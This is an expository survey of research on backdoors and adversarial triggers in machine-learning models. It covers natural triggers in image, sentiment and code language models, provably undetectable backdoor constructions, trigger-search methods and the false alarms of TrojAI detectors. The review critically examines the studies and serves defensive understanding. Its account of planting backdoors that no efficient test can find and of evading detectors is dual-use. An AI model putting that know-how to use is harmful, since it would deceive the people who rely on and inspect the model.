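Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, attacked models that decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first.

This happened because of how people wrote the training data. Crowd workers saw a caption, such as one about a man playing a guitar, and had to write a sentence that contradicted it. One easy way was to write that nobody was playing. "Nobody" therefore appeared mostly in contradictions, and the models learned to treat the word as a sign of contradiction. The workers were honest and their labels were correct, but their habits created a shortcut that an attacker could exploit with a single word.

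### 315 triggers in 54 models

Tao and colleagues tested whether ordinary models respond to the kinds of trigger that attackers inject. They took the form and size of the trigger from each of 20 published backdoor attacks, then searched for similar triggers in models that they had no reason to think anyone had poisoned.

The search covered 40 image classifiers chosen at random from public sources and 14 language models from a public collection. Half of the image classifiers came from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and were trained on ImageNet. The other half came from two popular software repositories and were trained on CIFAR-10. Ten of the language models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and four sort news stories by topic. A trigger counted as valid only if it was no larger than the injected trigger it imitated.

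"Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models" reports 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Of the three existing scanners tried on the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24 and the best found 65, all of them patches.

The most striking image trigger was a patch for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier. The patch covers 0.9% of the picture, or about 22 by 22 pixels out of 224 by 224. When it was pasted onto the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG16 classified 93.82% of them as the target label. The injected patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6%, about five times the area.

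In one of the sentiment models, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of about 90% of test reviews in each of two collections. The figure presumably refers to positive reviews, since the printed example turns a positive review negative. Tao and colleagues do not explain why this word works. It might have gained a negative association from reviewers mentioning the website Rotten Tomatoes, but that is a guess. Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", turned negative reviews positive. It resembles the five office words in the invented spam filter, since it adds words that a model should associate with praise.

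Most of the language triggers had a success rate above 80% with ten words or fewer. Four-word triggers succeeded more than 94% of the time on three common models trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and triggers of two to six words succeeded more than 90% of the time on the news models. The searches used only 40 to 80 example texts.

Tao and colleagues report the success rates of eleven types of universal triggers on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. Each type in the table is named after the injected attack that the search imitated.

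| Trigger type | What it does to an image | Average success rate | Range across the 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Replaces half of it | 99.95% | 99.86–100% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise everywhere | 95.53% | 73.45–99.60% |
| DFST | Changes its style, for example to sunrise light | 89.78% | 74.12–98.08% |
| Patch | Covers a small area with a fixed pattern | 88.31% | 75.89–95.54% |
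| Blend | Mixes in a second pattern at low strength | 86.39% | 61.34–99.91% |
| Dynamic | Adds a patch whose place and pattern depend on the image | 83.58% | 59.10–97.96% |
| Reflection | Imitates a reflection in glass | 79.72% | 60.47–91.89% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 39.32–86.31% |
| Filter | Applies a colour filter | 67.99% | 29.51–94.41% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, chosen separately for each image | 57.73% | 37.46–82.08% |
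| WaNet | Bends lines slightly | 31.50% | 18.90–46.38% |

Even the WaNet triggers did better than the 10% expected from guessing, but Tao and colleagues treat them as failures and conclude that such natural backdoors do not exist "in the wild". This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the search only approximated bending. It passed each image through a network that encodes it, alters the code slightly and decodes it again. A low success rate could mean that the models resist bent lines or that the approximation is poor.

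### How much the success rates show

For each model and trigger type, the table shows the highest rate among the five or six target labels that Tao and colleagues tried. If a patch search reached 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 95% for five labels, the table would show 95%, although the average is 68%. The maximum is the right figure for an attacker who would accept any of those labels, but it may be too high for an attacker who needs a specific one, such as "speed limit sign" for a stop sign.

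A second difficulty is that the altered input may no longer belong to its original class. Tao and colleagues' formal definition requires that a trigger not change how people classify the image. Since nobody can write human judgement as a formula, they instead limit how far the trigger can change the image, and they report no test with people. This limit is convincing for a patch that covers 0.9% of a photograph, which can hardly hide the subject, but much less convincing for composite triggers, which may replace half of the image.

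In the injected version of the composite attack, the attacker teaches a model to answer "cat" whenever an aeroplane appears in a picture of a car, which is plainly wrong. A search in an untampered model can fill half of the picture with anything that leads to the target label, including parts of an object from the target class. If half of a dog picture shows a cat, "cat" is a reasonable answer. Tao and colleagues say that the near-perfect rate of 99.95% is unsurprising, because half an image from another class will very likely change the result. The rate is therefore poor evidence of a weakness. Their broader finding does not depend on it, since the patch search exceeded 75% on all 20 models.

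For the dynamic and input-aware types, the "trigger" is a fixed function that can produce a new pattern for every image. A flexible enough function could make a separate adversarial example for each image, so these searches may only have found that well-known weakness. They also needed thousands of images, while searches for the other types needed a few hundred at most.

The total of 315 has limited meaning because it depends on how many labels and trigger types the researchers tried and how high a success rate they required. The validity rule limits a trigger's size, and the formal definition requires only that the loss on altered inputs fall below a "small" threshold. In 2022, Tao and colleagues reported 315 natural backdoors in 56 models, with at least one in each. The later version leaves out two models that analyse compiled programs, yet the total is still 315. Unless the new searches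 found other backdoors to replace the ones in those two models, one of the totals must be slightly wrong.

Tao and colleagues also trained three CIFAR-10 models themselves, and patch triggers for these succeeded on 92% to 95% of images, so tampering is not needed to explain the results. The downloaded models could still in principle contain injected backdoors, because the researchers relied on the sources' reputations and did not inspect how each model was trained.

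### Do the triggers come from the data?

A trigger that exploits something in the training data should also work on other models trained on the same data, while one that exploits an accident of a single training run, such as the random starting weights in Melamed and colleagues' theorem, should fail on them. Tao and colleagues tested this with eight published CIFAR-10 models of different designs. They built four triggers to work on three of the models at once, then tried them on the other five. Two triggers were patches and two changed the image's style, and each pair had one universal and one label-specific trigger.

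Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time on models that the search had never used. The universal style trigger was weaker and worked on about half of the test images for three of the models. Chance features of a single training run cannot explain this much transfer.

Tao and colleagues trained three models of their own, each on a different random 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They searched each model for a patch and tried that patch on all three.

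| Source of the patch | Success on model 0 | Success on model 1 | Success on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model 1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Model 2 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

All three patches consisted mainly of blue pixels, and the patch from model 0 worked better on model 2 than on model 0. But any two random 80% samples share about four-fifths of their images, so this test cannot show whether the trigger depends on particular images or on patterns that any similar collection would contain.

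How well a trigger works on other networks also depends on their design. Triggers that Tao and colleagues built on two VGG networks worked well on other VGG networks but usually much less well on other designs. One label-specific patch, however, worked on all the designs they tried.

They also compared ResNet-50, which applies small filters across the image, with a vision transformer, which divides the image into pieces and relates them to one another. Triggers from ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, but a label-specific trigger from the transformer had a success rate of 80.4% on the transformer and 72.4% on ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger contained visible features of the target class, while the ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels. This fits the earlier dispute between Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran, in which some adversarial examples contained patterns that other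 networks also use and some did not.

Tao and colleagues retrained one network several times, changing one setting each time, and tested the old triggers on the retrained networks. Smaller batches, meaning fewer images per training step, lowered the success rates by about 20 percentage points. Most other changes had less effect, and the triggers generally still worked on around half of the images or more. A lower success rate does not mean that the retrained network is safer, since a new search might find a different trigger that works just as well.

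They conclude from these results that the composition of the data set is the main cause. The transfer results do suggest a cause that the models share, and the training data is the obvious candidate. But every model in these tests was trained on CIFAR-10, and the experiments varied the network and the settings while keeping the data nearly the same, so the results cannot show which property of the data is responsible. A direct test would remove a suspected pattern from the training images, retrain the network and check whether the trigger stopped working.

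### Variable names in program code

Code is a good place to look for natural triggers because renaming a variable throughout a program does not change what the program does. The correct answer to a question such as "does this code contain a defect?" is therefore guaranteed to stay the same, and nobody has to guess how a person would judge the altered input.

Chen and colleagues searched for variable and function names that act as triggers in three models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) and two general code models (StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder). The four tasks were to detect defects, find code that matches a query, summarise code in a sentence, and repair code. For example, the target in summaries was to replace "open" with "close", and in repairs it was to replace "true" with "false". The combinations of model, task and target made 44 scenarios.

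Triggers can be odd or ordinary names. Renaming "device_id" to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT classify a defective piece of code as free of defects. For the query "Read credentials from file", changing the name "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code with a hard-coded secret key from sixth to second place in CodeBERT's results.

The success rates varied greatly by task and model.

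| Task | Models | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 2.84% | 73.82% |
| Summarising | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 0.98% | 22.43% |
| Summarising | StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder | 2.58% | 10.35% |
| Repair | CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder | 1.21% | 9.07% |

Code search ranks results instead of assigning labels, so Chen and colleagues measured how far down the list the altered code appeared. Its average position was between 24% and 32% of the way down.

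Chen and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models. This is fair for defect detection in UniXcoder, where the two triggers worked on 62% and 74% of inputs. But in 30 of the 38 scenarios with a success rate, the trigger worked on fewer than 10% of inputs. Tao and colleagues would hardly have counted such a trigger, since they dismissed WaNet triggers whose success rate averaged 31.5%. The difference in success rates is partly due to the tasks. A defect detector chooses between two labels, whereas a summary can be wrong in many ways without containing the one word the attacker wants.

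When Chen and colleagues poisoned the three defect detectors with two published attacks, the injected triggers had success rates close to 100%, while natural triggers averaged 38% in CodeBERT, 6% in CodeT5 and 68% in UniXcoder. Tao and colleagues, in contrast, describe natural backdoors as just as exploitable as injected ones. The two studies differ in the kind of input, the search method and what they count as success, all of which affect the comparison.

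### Words that go with the label

Chen and colleagues had a more specific idea of what in the data might cause the triggers. They suspected that some words in code appear unusually often with the target, as "nobody" did with contradictions. For each word, they calculated the share of its occurrences that came with the target, then converted this share to a z-score,

z = (share - average share) / standard deviation,

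where the average and standard deviation are taken over the whole vocabulary. Suppose words on average have 10% of their occurrences with the target, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A word with 42.5% would have a z-score of 6.5. They treated any word above 3 as biased.

In CodeBERT, every trigger examined for code search and summarisation contained at least one biased word. The trigger for queries about files was "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", in which "filename" has a z-score of 6.5. The trigger that changed "write" to "read" in summaries contained "read" three times, with different capitalisation.

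They then removed one word at a time from the triggers. Removing the biased word "filename" from the search trigger moved the altered code from an average of 31% of the way down the list to 41%. Removing unbiased words usually made little difference. But the five most biased words together made a poor trigger, only slightly better than five random words, so a biased word's effect also depends on the other words in the trigger.

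The removal test shows that the model's response depends on the biased word. Chen and colleagues describe this as evidence of a causal role, but they changed the triggers and not the training data, so the test doesn't show that the word's frequency in the data created the response. Testing that would require balancing the word across the training examples, retraining the model and searching for triggers again. Tao and colleagues' tests also lack this experiment.

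Some of these responses may not be faults. A function with a variable called "filename" probably does deal with files, and a model that ignored names would be worse at finding code. Chen and colleagues accept that the boundary is unclear. They reserve "natural backdoor" for cases in which a model relies on a feature far more than the rest of the code justifies, but give no threshold. The word "refreshing" in a film review raises the same difficulty.

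Their transfer results fit the idea that data matters. Triggers worked on other models trained on the same data, and on models of the same design trained on a different programming language, though usually less well than on the original model. Triggers transferred better between models that shared data than between models that shared a design. When they retrained CodeBERT's defect detector with different settings, the success rate of the old triggers stayed at around 40%.

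An attacker may be able to find triggers for a model whose weights are secret by searching an imitation of it. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the code summaries of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model available only through queries, and searched the small model for triggers for four targets. One search failed on the small model, two found triggers that had no effect on GPT-3.5, and the fourth found a trigger that worked on GPT-3.5 for 12% of inputs. This shows that such an attack is possible, but not that it is reliable. Chen and colleagues did not try it on more recent models.

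### What a search can miss

A trigger that works on thousands of unseen inputs proves that the weakness exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because gradient descent can settle on a poor trigger when a better one is available. Some of Tao and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. On ImageNet, their label-specific patches generally had lower success rates than their universal ones, even though a universal trigger for a given label also works, on average, on the individual classes. The chosen pairs of classes may have been unusually hard, or the search may have missed the best patches.

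Searches also tend to find variations on a single trigger, as Chen and colleagues noticed with their original method. They changed it to restart after ten updates without improvement and to avoid words from triggers it had already found. In one of the defect detection scenarios, the share of distinct words among the triggers rose from 21% to 93%, while the average success rate stayed at about a third. The original method had missed most of these triggers even though they worked about as well.

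A search is also limited to the forms of trigger it covers. Tao and colleagues tried a fixed change to the frequencies that make up an image, a form that none of the injected attacks in their collection used. The change looks like raindrops or ripples on the picture and had an average success rate of 89.4% on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. A scanner that looked only for known forms would have reported nothing. In code, Chen and colleagues could search only for names. Indentation, loops and other structures might also act as triggers, but a program has to remain valid, so a search cannot change its structure in the small steps that gradient descent requires.

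Neither study measured how often attackers use natural triggers, because the researchers inserted every trigger themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that programmers might also set off a trigger by accident, and they looked for the trigger words in existing code. "Filename" appears in 3.66% of the Python examples, so that trigger must occur regularly. For the long name that fooled the defect detector, they found GitHub files that contain all five of its words somewhere, which is weak evidence of how often anyone would combine them in one name.

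A complete search would be very large even for a known form of trigger. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so there are 999,000 pairs of a starting class and a different target class. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target labels for universal triggers and three to five pairs for label-specific ones.

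## Telling accidental weaknesses from planted ones

Someone who finds a trigger in a downloaded model will want to know whether anybody planted it before deciding whether to throw the model away, retrain it or accuse its maker. Theorists have shown that the training data and the finished weights do not always show whether a trigger was planted. In trials, detectors can often tell planted triggers from natural ones, but mostly when the planted ones take a form the detector's designers expected.

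### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about what untampered data look like, the owner of a data set cannot find the training examples a poisoner has changed. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and kept the label "cat". A model trained on the resulting data was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture from another class. Every label was correct, and more careful editing could have made the pictures pass for ordinary photographs.

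Now suppose that a second collection contains the same pictures, but the cats wore hats because their owners found it funny. A model would learn the same response from it. A detector that examines only the pictures and labels receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the collections.

Khaddaj and colleagues also describe triggers in unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

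This argument rests on examples rather than a formal proof, but it is hard to rebut while "natural" has no precise meaning. A statistician who knows that honest data follow a normal distribution can treat whatever doesn't fit as suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so detectors rely on other assumptions, for example that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can choose a trigger that breaks it, such as the hat, which isn't small.

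### Assuming that the planted feature is the strongest

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) be the average margin by which models favour the given label on examples with the feature, when exactly k other examples with it are in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

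s(k) = g(k + 1) - g(k).

Suppose 500 images contain a planted trigger (the numbers here are invented). The margin on such an image is -4 if none of the others are in the training set and 6 if all of them are, so the trigger's average strength is about 10/500 = 0.02 per image. If a natural feature also appears in 500 images but its margin rises only from 1 to 4, its average strength is 0.006. The assumption is that, at a chosen k, the planted trigger is stronger by at least δ than every other feature with the same number of examples.

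This is expected because a useful backdoor needs g to start low and end high, so g must climb steeply somewhere. If g climbed more steeply for another feature, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one. But g may be flat at the k where someone measures it. In one experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, and measured strength by training on random halves of the data. Each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the models to learn the trigger fully, so one more image made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and it separated poisoned from clean images with a score of 60.9, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When they trained on random 30% samples instead, the score rose to 99.3.

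They trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data and fitted a linear formula that predicts how much each training example affects the output on every other. Under their assumption, if the formula is accurate enough and δ is large enough, the group of examples that most strongly support one another is guaranteed to be exactly the planted group. Finding that group exactly would take too long, so they searched for it approximately and removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in the experiment above). Across eight experiments, retrained models then correctly labelled 83% to 85% of images with the trigger, up from between 11% and 76%.

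The guarantee applies only if someone planted a trigger. On untampered data, the procedure would still return the strongest feature, perhaps tennis balls, and discard the images that contain it. It can therefore protect a model without showing who, if anyone, planted the trigger.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer can also hide a backdoor from someone who examines the finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model. It then secretly tells loan applicants, for a fee, how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

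Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The trainer adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the low-order digits, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, so sending test inputs won't reveal the change, but someone who reads the model's code might notice the check.

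The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose label is the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws each vector gᵢ from a normal distribution, leaves it fixed and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random vectors, drawing them from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = -cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the label. An inspector would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell the doctored vectors from honest ones, and cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve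 these problems.

### Four differences from natural adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues contrast these backdoors with natural adversarial examples in four ways, the most important being who can exploit them. Anyone may be able to find and exploit a model's natural adversarial examples, but using a planted backdoor requires a secret key. With the signature construction, seeing altered inputs does not help an outsider alter a new one. The cosine network is less secure because every altered input is the original plus the key, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to recover the key and use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both invisible to someone who reads the weights and unusable without the key.

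Robust training does not rule out a planted backdoor. Even if an algorithm always produced classifiers without adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could return a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input, yet that no efficient test can distinguish from the algorithm's output. Efficient tests of a finished model therefore cannot certify its robustness if the trainer is untrustworthy.

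Verifying the training is not enough either. The bank could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but the company could tamper with the random numbers and still supply that proof.

The last difference is the size of the input change needed to exploit the weakness. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a planted weakness needs a change of about d^ε, where d is the number of input values and ε is any small number above zero. They describe this as far smaller than the √d that natural adversarial examples require. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, the two sizes are about 2.5 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

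This comparison is fair for the number of values changed, but not for the Euclidean length of the change. The theorem limits both to d^ε. For natural examples, √d is about the right scale for the number of values. Mahloujifar and colleagues' bound for 10,000 independent features was 304 changes. But √d is far too large for Euclidean length, since it is the typical length of a whole list of d standard normal numbers. At an error rate of 1%, the Gaussian formula puts half of all such lists within 2.33 of a mistake, however large d is. The planted change therefore has no clear advantage in length, and for large enough d it is longer than the natural one.

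The later paper *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious problem, a finding it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the cosine network than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer little that an ordinary attacker couldn't get.

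### Hiding a backdoor from unlimited computing power

The July 2026 construction of Bogdanov and colleagues is undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. In the honest version, the network's first layer multiplies the n input values by a table A of standard normal numbers, which reduces them to m values, and training never changes the table. The dishonest trainer first picks a secret list z of n numbers, each 1 or -1. They then draw each row of A from the same normal distribution, but on the condition that its product with z is almost zero. For any input x,

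A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x.

The doctored tables have almost the same distribution as honest ones when m is much smaller than n. No test, however slow, can tell the two apart with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If n is a million and m is a thousand, this limit is about 3%.

Honest tables also have secret lists of this kind, although under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find one efficiently. The honest and doctored models therefore have the same weakness, but the dishonest trainer knows where it is in the doctored model and can exploit it at will. In the honest model, the weakness is accidental and practically useless to an attacker. Inspecting the weights will hardly ever show which model was doctored.

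This backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the network, which is the reverse of what a trigger does. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that roughly preserve distances. An ordinary classifier fails the second requirement because its layers narrow to one output per class, so Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. That network had n = 784 and m = 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57, and the theorem guarantees little about whether an inspector could detect the tampering. The researchers leave the exact figure for future work.

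In tests on a single layer with 100 input values, the secret list produced an output between 200 and 400 million times smaller than the best list found by three other algorithms. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor this strong, although Bogdanov and colleagues think it's plausible that no efficient test would detect it. They also mention two other 2026 constructions that target ordinary image classifiers. The evidence that these are undetectable is either experimental or limited to inspectors with realistic computing power.

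### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

The proofs show what a skilled attacker could do, but most detectors are built to find cruder triggers, such as a coloured patch. TrojAI, a competition that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran over several years, tested how well detectors find such triggers. In each round, the organisers mixed clean and poisoned models, and teams had to identify the poisoned ones. The organisers had trained the models, so they knew which ones were poisoned.

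Detectors that search for triggers raised many false alarms on clean models. In round 2, the models classified synthetic traffic signs, and the planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran ABS, a trigger-inversion detector that flags a model if it finds a small trigger. When they let it search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. A lower limit would have reduced the false alarms but missed the larger planted triggers.

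Small natural triggers also exist, especially between similar classes. One clean model had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and ABS found a trigger that resembled the symbol. Liu and colleagues pasted a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing a junco's eyes and beak onto photographs of hummingbirds, and an ordinary ImageNet model mislabelled 78% of them as juncos.

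Their method, EX-RAY, tries to separate natural from planted triggers by what they are made of.

1. It takes the classes that the trigger connects, such as hummingbird and junco, and finds the smallest group of neurons whose values it can swap between their images to swap the labels.
2. It repeats this with hummingbird images and the same images with the trigger added.
3. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY calls it natural. Otherwise it calls the trigger planted.

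In rounds 2 to 4, EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. It depends on the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. If an attacker used poisoning to make a model rely even more heavily on beaks, the planted trigger would be made of natural features, and EX-RAY would probably not flag it.

### Clean models that most detectors flagged

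In findings published in January 2026, TrojAI's evaluators took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. Over the first twelve rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (7%) made the list. The share varied from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

In round 2, only 2 of the 72 clean test models made the list, despite the hundreds of false alarms from ABS. These figures are compatible because the list counts errors that many tuned detectors shared, while the false alarms came from a single detector with a generous size limit.

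To find what the listed models had in common, analysts at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory compared them, for each training setting, with 10,000 equally large random groups of clean models. In rounds 4 and 5, the listed models tended to have undergone stronger adversarial training than the others. In round 5, half of them came from just one of the eleven data sets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. The listed models in rounds 6 and 9 also came disproportionately from one source. Many listed models had unusual losses at the end of training, but these were not consistently high or low.

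None of these patterns held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms. The analysts also tested many settings at a 95% threshold, at which about one irrelevant setting in twenty would pass by chance. This makes Round 4 weak evidence, because its list had only six models and only one setting passed. Detectors may also raise a false alarm for reasons other than a natural trigger. Models trained on the grocery reviews might have exploitable weaknesses, or they might only look unfamiliar to a detector trained on other models.

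### Patches on traffic signs

To test whether clean models had triggers, the evaluators attacked the models from round 11, which classified traffic signs in images of 256 by 256 pixels. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the top right corner of the background. For each attack, they chose a random class of sign and tried to make the model consistently classify its images as one wrong class. They ran every attack five times on each model and recorded the median and best success rates.

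| Place | Size | How well the patches worked |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 48 × 48 pixels (3.5% of the image) | Consistently high success |
| Background | 32 × 32 pixels (1.6%) | Slightly lower, with more variation between models |
| Background | 16 × 16 pixels (0.4%) | Median usually below 20%, but high for a few models |
| Sign | 50–75% of the sign | High, with more variation than large background patches |
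| Sign | 35–50% of the sign | Lower and more varied |
| Sign | 5–15% of the sign | Better on average than small background patches |

A large patch may succeed by hiding the sign or by replacing it as the main object in the picture. The evaluators therefore tried patches that were plain black, contained random noise or showed an unfamiliar sign. On the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. On the sign, they worked better, as expected when a patch covers the sign, but small patches with noise or unfamiliar signs almost always had success rates below 10%. Optimised patches always worked best, so the models were responding to what the patches contained.

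Small patches on signs matter most for the comparison, because the planted patches in round 11 had that form. Most of these attacks had similar success rates on clean and poisoned models, but only the poisoned models had a group of unusually successful ones, above 80%. Many of these reproduced the planted trigger. When a planted trigger attacked the starting class, 73% of the patches sent images to that trigger's target class, and most of the recovered patches also looked like the trigger. When no planted trigger attacked the starting class, 18% of the patches sent images to a planted trigger's target class. After the evaluators removed every patch that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger, the success rates for clean and poisoned models were similar for all six kinds of attack.

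They concluded that natural triggers are weaker than planted ones, which the organisers had designed to work almost 100% of the time. They state that no small patch on a sign exceeded 80% if it shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger. As worded, this contradicts their own results, because the recovered triggers shared those classes and exceeded 80%. They presumably meant patches that did *not* share a class. Even then, the limit fails if the 18% figure describes only patches above 80%, because most of those patches would be unconnected with a planted trigger. The limit can hold if the percentages cover all small patches, or if it refers to medians. So 80% is best read as a rough indication of where natural triggers become less common.

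The evaluators also concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to interfere with the competition's scores. Round 11 was an easy test of this, since only 1 of its 108 clean models was misclassified by half the detectors. Rounds 5 and 9, with 36 and 22 such models, would have been harder tests.

### Aerial photographs and the time of day

A clean model can also have a weakness that nobody finds by optimising a patch. The evaluators' example is a classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch at a base so that the classifier classifies the base as a school.

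They looked for such associations in a vision transformer trained on a collection of more than a million satellite images, which labelled 67% of images correctly. For each kind of building, they compared the error rate p inside a range of conditions, such as an hour of the day, with the rate p′ outside it. The score was

z = (p - p′) / √(p*(1 - p*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where n and n′ are the numbers of images and p* is the error rate for both groups together. For military facilities, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 scored -14.3. A negative score appears to mean fewer errors in that hour, so an opponent would want satellites to photograph the base at other times.

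A score of this size rules out chance, but it doesn't measure how useful the weakness is, because the score grows with the number of images. Error rates of 30% and 36% give a score of -9.0 with 10,000 images in each group and -1.3 with 200. The method also assumes that conditions such as time and place are independent. Military facilities in map zones 36 to 40, which run through East Africa and the Middle East, scored -15.5. If the collection records times in universal time, 8:00 to 9:00 is late morning or about noon there, when many imaging satellites pass over, so the scores for that hour and those zones may reflect the same photographs. The evaluators call the analysis exploratory and have not yet tested whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

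### Why the studies disagree about strength

The TrojAI conclusion conflicts with Tao and colleagues' claim that attackers can exploit natural and injected backdoors equally well.

| Study and trigger | What the figure is | Natural | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, patches on CIFAR-10 | Best of several target labels, averaged over 20 models | 88% | – |
| Tao and colleagues, patch on 0.9% of an ImageNet photograph | One example | 94% | – |
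| Liu and colleagues, beak patch | One example with two similar classes | 78% | – |
| TrojAI, small patch on the background | Typical median of five attempts | Below 20% | – |
| TrojAI, small patch on the sign | Rough upper limit | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, names in code | Averages for three defect detectors | 6%, 38% and 68% | Close to 100% |

Much of the gap comes from what each team chose to report. Tao and colleagues report the best result among several target labels. The TrojAI evaluators instead picked the starting class at random and emphasised the median of five attempts, which is closer to what an attacker can expect from one attempt at a random class.

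Size and placement explain more of it. The 0.9% patch is between TrojAI's small and medium background patches as a share of the image. But the search by Tao and colleagues could put the patch wherever it worked best, while TrojAI's background patches had to stay in one corner. TrojAI's patches also had to work in simulated rain and fog, on models with varying amounts of adversarial training.

Tao and colleagues suggest that untampered models can be more vulnerable than poisoned ones, because the triggers for untampered models can be smaller. But the attacker chooses the size of an injected trigger, and whoever planted the larger patch in this comparison may not have needed a smaller one. A fair comparison would require planting triggers of 0.9% and measuring both kinds on the same model with the same labels.

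The results are therefore consistent if "equally" means that both kinds of trigger can work well enough for an attack, but they do not support the claim that natural triggers are as reliable as planted ones. Where researchers measured both in the same setting, as in TrojAI and in Chen and colleagues' work on code, the planted triggers worked nearly every time and the natural ones usually did not.

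### Attributing blame

A small trigger that works on almost every input is therefore some evidence of planting, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a competition where half the models are poisoned, 95% of the models it flags are poisoned. If only one downloaded model in a hundred is poisoned, only 15% of flagged models are, so most accusations based on the detector would be false.

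Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should blame a model's creators for triggers that arise because two classes are alike, since any model that separates hummingbirds from juncos may have them. They suggest that creators publish measures of how similar the classes are, so that users know where to expect these triggers. But a natural trigger between two dissimilar classes suggests that some feature is too common in the data for one class. The creators could have corrected that, so they may be careless even if they are not malicious.

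Finding no trigger doesn't clear a trainer either, given what Goldwasser and colleagues proved. Better evidence comes from records of the training, including where the data and code came from and who supplied the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client provide the randomness, or that several servers generate it jointly so that one honest server is enough. The trainer would also have to prove that they used that randomness, which takes considerably more computation than the training alone. This protects a client who only rents computing power, but is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the training procedure.

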